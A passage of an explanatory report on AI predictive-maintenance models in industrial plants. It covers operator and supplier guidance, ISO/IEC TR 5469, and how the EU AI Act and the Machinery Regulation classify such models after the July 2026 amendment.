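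The guidance applies this advice to the fictional generator project mentioned earlier. The project aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and to improve overall equipment effectiveness by 10%. It also requires that false alarms be rare and that data collection use no more than 80% of network capacity.

The example lists premature replacement as the only risk and sets no target for missed failures, so a project could meet all its targets while making the plant less safe. Cancelling inspections cuts maintenance costs immediately, but the resulting breakdowns may come a year or two later. A plant that copies the example should add "the generator fails without warning" to the risks and report how many of the total failures the model predicted at least 30 days ahead.

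The guidance tells operators to find out how often a system produces false negatives. It also recommends performance thresholds below which the plant returns to a system without AI, and these could serve as conditions for withdrawing automation. Logs should identify the AI separately so that investigators can tell its decisions from those of a person or another machine.

In a second example, a maintenance model can only read OT data. Software checks its downtime predictions for outliers, and staff record all inputs and outputs. The outlier check could reveal a broken model or a clumsy attack, but it is less useful for finding a missed fault, because the prediction for that machine looks normal.

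The guidance is stronger on what to ask of suppliers. Contracts should require them to explain what AI their products contain and to tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. The operator should also control when AI features are on. A plant could also ask how many real failures the supplier's claimed detection rate is based on.

### ISO/IEC work on AI in safety functions

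ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the main international document on this subject. As a technical report, it describes methods but sets no requirements for products. It complements existing standards such as IEC 61508.

The report classifies AI partly by how it relates to a safety function. Some AI makes decisions within the function, some can affect it indirectly, and some cannot affect it because engineers have separated the two. A maintenance model that schedules only bearing changes should belong to the last group if the plant keeps it separate from the protection system. If the model can also postpone a shutdown valve test, it affects a safety function indirectly and needs much closer examination.

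ISO and IEC have been working on a follow-up that sets requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still a draft in 2025. Buyers should check its current status before citing it in a contract. In December 2025, CISA and its partners observed that international AI standards were still mainly designed for ordinary IT, and that AI might not meet OT's strict safety standards.

### When the EU AI Act applies

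The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. A maintenance model can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product or of critical infrastructure.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment from July 2026, clarified that a safety component is one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI that serves only efficiency, convenience or automation does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the rules just by advertising a model as a way to save money.

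The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation two months before the amendment, treat detecting worn parts as a safety function if neglecting those parts could cause physical harm. They count missed faults, false alarms and drift as malfunctions.

An AI safety component in a regulated product falls into the high-risk category only if the product also needs a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body normally checks it before sale. Some pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres need one, but most ordinary pumps do not. The component stays in the high-risk category even if the manufacturer avoids the outside check by following official standards.

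For critical infrastructure, the act covers safety components used in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In the draft, the European Commission limits this to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical. It also excludes the oil sector, so this part of the act would not cover an oil terminal.

The draft is less clear about which maintenance models count. Its general rule covers AI that detects a need for maintenance if skipping the work could directly endanger the infrastructure and cause physical harm. But the draft excludes both of its examples of predictive maintenance, because the road model is only one of several precautions and the gas pipeline's safety systems work independently of the model.

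By that reasoning, automation could change a model's legal status. A model that adds warnings to an existing inspection programme is one precaution among several. If the plant then lets the model cancel inspections, it loses some of the other precautions, and the argument for treating the model as low-risk weakens.

The draft is also inconsistent about human approval. It says that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, apart from a few exemptions for narrow or preparatory tasks. Yet it excludes a model that predicts power outages partly because the model's output is only advice to an operator. A plant should not assume that the rules don't apply to its model because a planner approves the output.

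The table applies the amended act and the draft to typical cases. Courts and regulators could decide differently.

| Maintenance model | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Predicts wear in cheap fans, where a failure only costs money | Outside |
| Predicts pipeline maintenance while independent safety systems stay in place | Outside, according to the draft |
| Detects wear that could directly endanger a designated critical power or water plant | High-risk |
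| Shuts down pressure equipment that needs a third-party assessment | High-risk |
| Warns of dangerous leaks from an ordinary pump at an oil terminal | A safety component, but probably not high-risk |

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. The amendment postponed those for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union said it did so because standards and national authorities were not in place on time. Most systems already on the market by the new dates will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment does not specify whether retraining a model counts as a significant design change.

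Under the act, a company that changes an AI system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk is treated as its provider, so a plant can also take on a supplier's duties. This could happen if a critical power plant bought a tool for displaying vibration scores and used it to cancel safety inspections. The original supplier must then share the tool's known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. Buyers should look for such an exclusion before they plan any automation.

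### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU and is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires third-party assessment of safety components that use machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour to perform safety functions. This requirement could cover a model that stops a machine when a person comes too close, but it would not normally cover one that only predicts bearing wear, because the machine's safety functions work without that model. It is less clear how the rule applies to a model that a supplier trains once and then freezes.

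The July 2026 amendment also removed machinery from the part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements apply directly. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, expects manufacturers to need, in principle, one conformity assessment instead of two.

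Trade unionists Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani (2026) are more critical, and argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the change leaves workers' protection in limbo for two years. They describe a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record explaining why. The requirements for AI in machinery were not due to apply until August 2027, so the amendment delays them by one year. But their content now depends on rules that the European Commission still has to write.

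Until standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply. Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk AI, which covers the supplier's quality management. The others are still in development.
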